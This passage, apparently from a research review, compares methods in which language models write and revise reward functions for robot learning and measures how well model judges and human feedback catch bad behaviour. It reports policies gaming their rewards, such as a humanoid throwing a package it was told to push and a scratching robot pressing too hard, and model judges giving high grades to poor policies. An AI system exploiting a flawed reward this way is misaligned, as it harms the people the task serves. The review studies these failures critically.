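The scratching robot is a different case, because Assistax's reference reward includes terms for contact force. The policy still scored well on that reward, so the problem is at least partly that the reward encodes force wrongly rather than omitting it. A brief spike in force may lower a total summed over 1,000 steps only slightly, though the paper doesn't test that explanation. Assistax also supplies a separate reward based on human preferences, which the search didn't use, and the policy scored poorly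 on it.

RDA and ERA-U instead rely on a judge, which saw only 20 still images from each run and so couldn't see how hard a robot was pressing. People had similar trouble with video. Their completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. Poor visibility only partly explains this, since the raters often didn't consider the humanoids' movements to be walking or crawling.

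On high-scoring policies, the model judge's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while people's ratings differed by about 0.23. The researchers conclude that the judge is least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one. That may be right, but some of the policies didn't deserve their high scores, so a low rating from the judge was not always a mistake.

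The researchers hypothesize that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about agents that optimize an incomplete reward more thoroughly. The researchers also warn against relying on a model's feedback alone. In their study, some camera angles hid the outcome from the judge, and nobody corrected this until a person looked at the clips.

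### Asking people which behaviour they prefer

REvolve used benchmark scores in the comparison above, but it was designed to use human preferences. In each round of the original experiments, ten people compared pairs of videos and ticked comments on what was good or needed work. Their choices determined which reward functions were kept, and GPT-4 used the comments to revise the functions.

Hazra and colleagues then asked new people to compare the final policies. The table gives each policy's Elo rating, a score borrowed from chess that starts at 1500 and rises when the policy wins a comparison.

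| Source of the reward | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic score | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic score | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved both methods on all three tasks. REvolve scored 46 to 72 Elo points higher than its automatic version, a modest gain that by the usual formula means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons. Each method ran only twice per task. People gave choices and comments together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

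Preferences can take less work to collect. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a person watches six videos in each of five rounds and picks the best and the worst, which amounts to 49 comparisons. The researchers used this method to train a humanoid to "jump like a real human", a task with no obvious metric, and it learned to jump stably, bending both legs. The method suits requirements that people can recognize but would struggle to write down.

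Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of leaving the model to fill the gaps. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, they deliberately gave GPT-4o a vague task for a racing game: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They counted a final agent as valid if its time in collisions and its time off the track stayed within limits based on an existing expert-designed agent.

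| Feedback after each round | Reward functions trained per round | Valid agents |
|---|---|---|
| A person's comments | 5 | 10 of 10 |
| A person's comments | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| A language model's comments | 5 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4o presumably had some idea of the concept, but the reward functions it wrote without a person's comments usually failed to produce sportsmanship. The comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game and the aims of the study, so an ordinary user's comments might help less. A newer model might need less help.

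Before training, the same system discarded poor reward functions using Muslimani and colleagues' Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and the preferences it had already collected. This method needed about 100 preferences to do comfortably better than guessing, but each run collected at most 40.

### Giving the judge measurements

*A Bird's-Eye View* recommends that a model judging behaviour also receive the measurements that matter, such as speed when the task is about speed. The racing study offers some support. Its judge agreed with people familiar with the game on 63% of pairs with only video, 71% with only simulator data, and 74% with both. The people agreed with one another 79% of the time.

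Better feedback can also rescue a requirement that the person did state. Lee and colleagues told a humanoid to walk behind a package, maintain contact and push it to a target. Eureka's rewards led it to throw the package, because the loop favoured any policy that got the package there. RDA splits the instruction into steps and has a model judge each one. In one run, the robot leaned its upper body against the box, and the judge noted that contact with the hands was weak. The model then changed the reward for pushing to

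reward = forward motion × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

With this formula, pushing with one hand or the chest earns nothing. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA's policies scored 0.70 for following the instruction and Eureka's scored 0.47, although RDA's policies succeeded slightly less often. GPT-4.1 gave those scores from video, so they are subject to some of the weaknesses of any visual judge.

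The instruction in this example did not mention hands. RDA's model added the requirement to use both hands when it divided the task into steps, so a model can supply a requirement that its user didn't state. But nobody asked a person whether using both hands mattered, and a user who only wanted the package kept on the floor might have been happy with the use of the chest instead.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) included how the robot should move in the task description, for example the order in which a robot dog's legs should move in a canter. This was not always enough, as Eureka's reward still produced a canter that scored 0.8% on a measure of the footfall pattern. ROOT, which adds comments from a video model and a record of earlier attempts, scored 70.5%. People who compared policies on three behaviours preferred ROOT's to those of other methods 51% to 63% of the time.

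The study also shows that a judge can misgrade a policy even with measurements. Three models graded the final policies using video from three angles, the task description and data from the simulator. They gave one method's trot an average of 3.94 out of 5, although it scored 0% on a measure combining balance, speed, leg coordination and smoothness.

ERA-U's judge also received data from the simulator, but ERA-U did not consistently achieve both success and naturalness on the Assistax and humanoid tasks. None of these studies tested whether adding force readings alone would have stopped the scratching robot from hurting its patient. Someone would first have to think to include them, and that person could also write a force limit into the task description.
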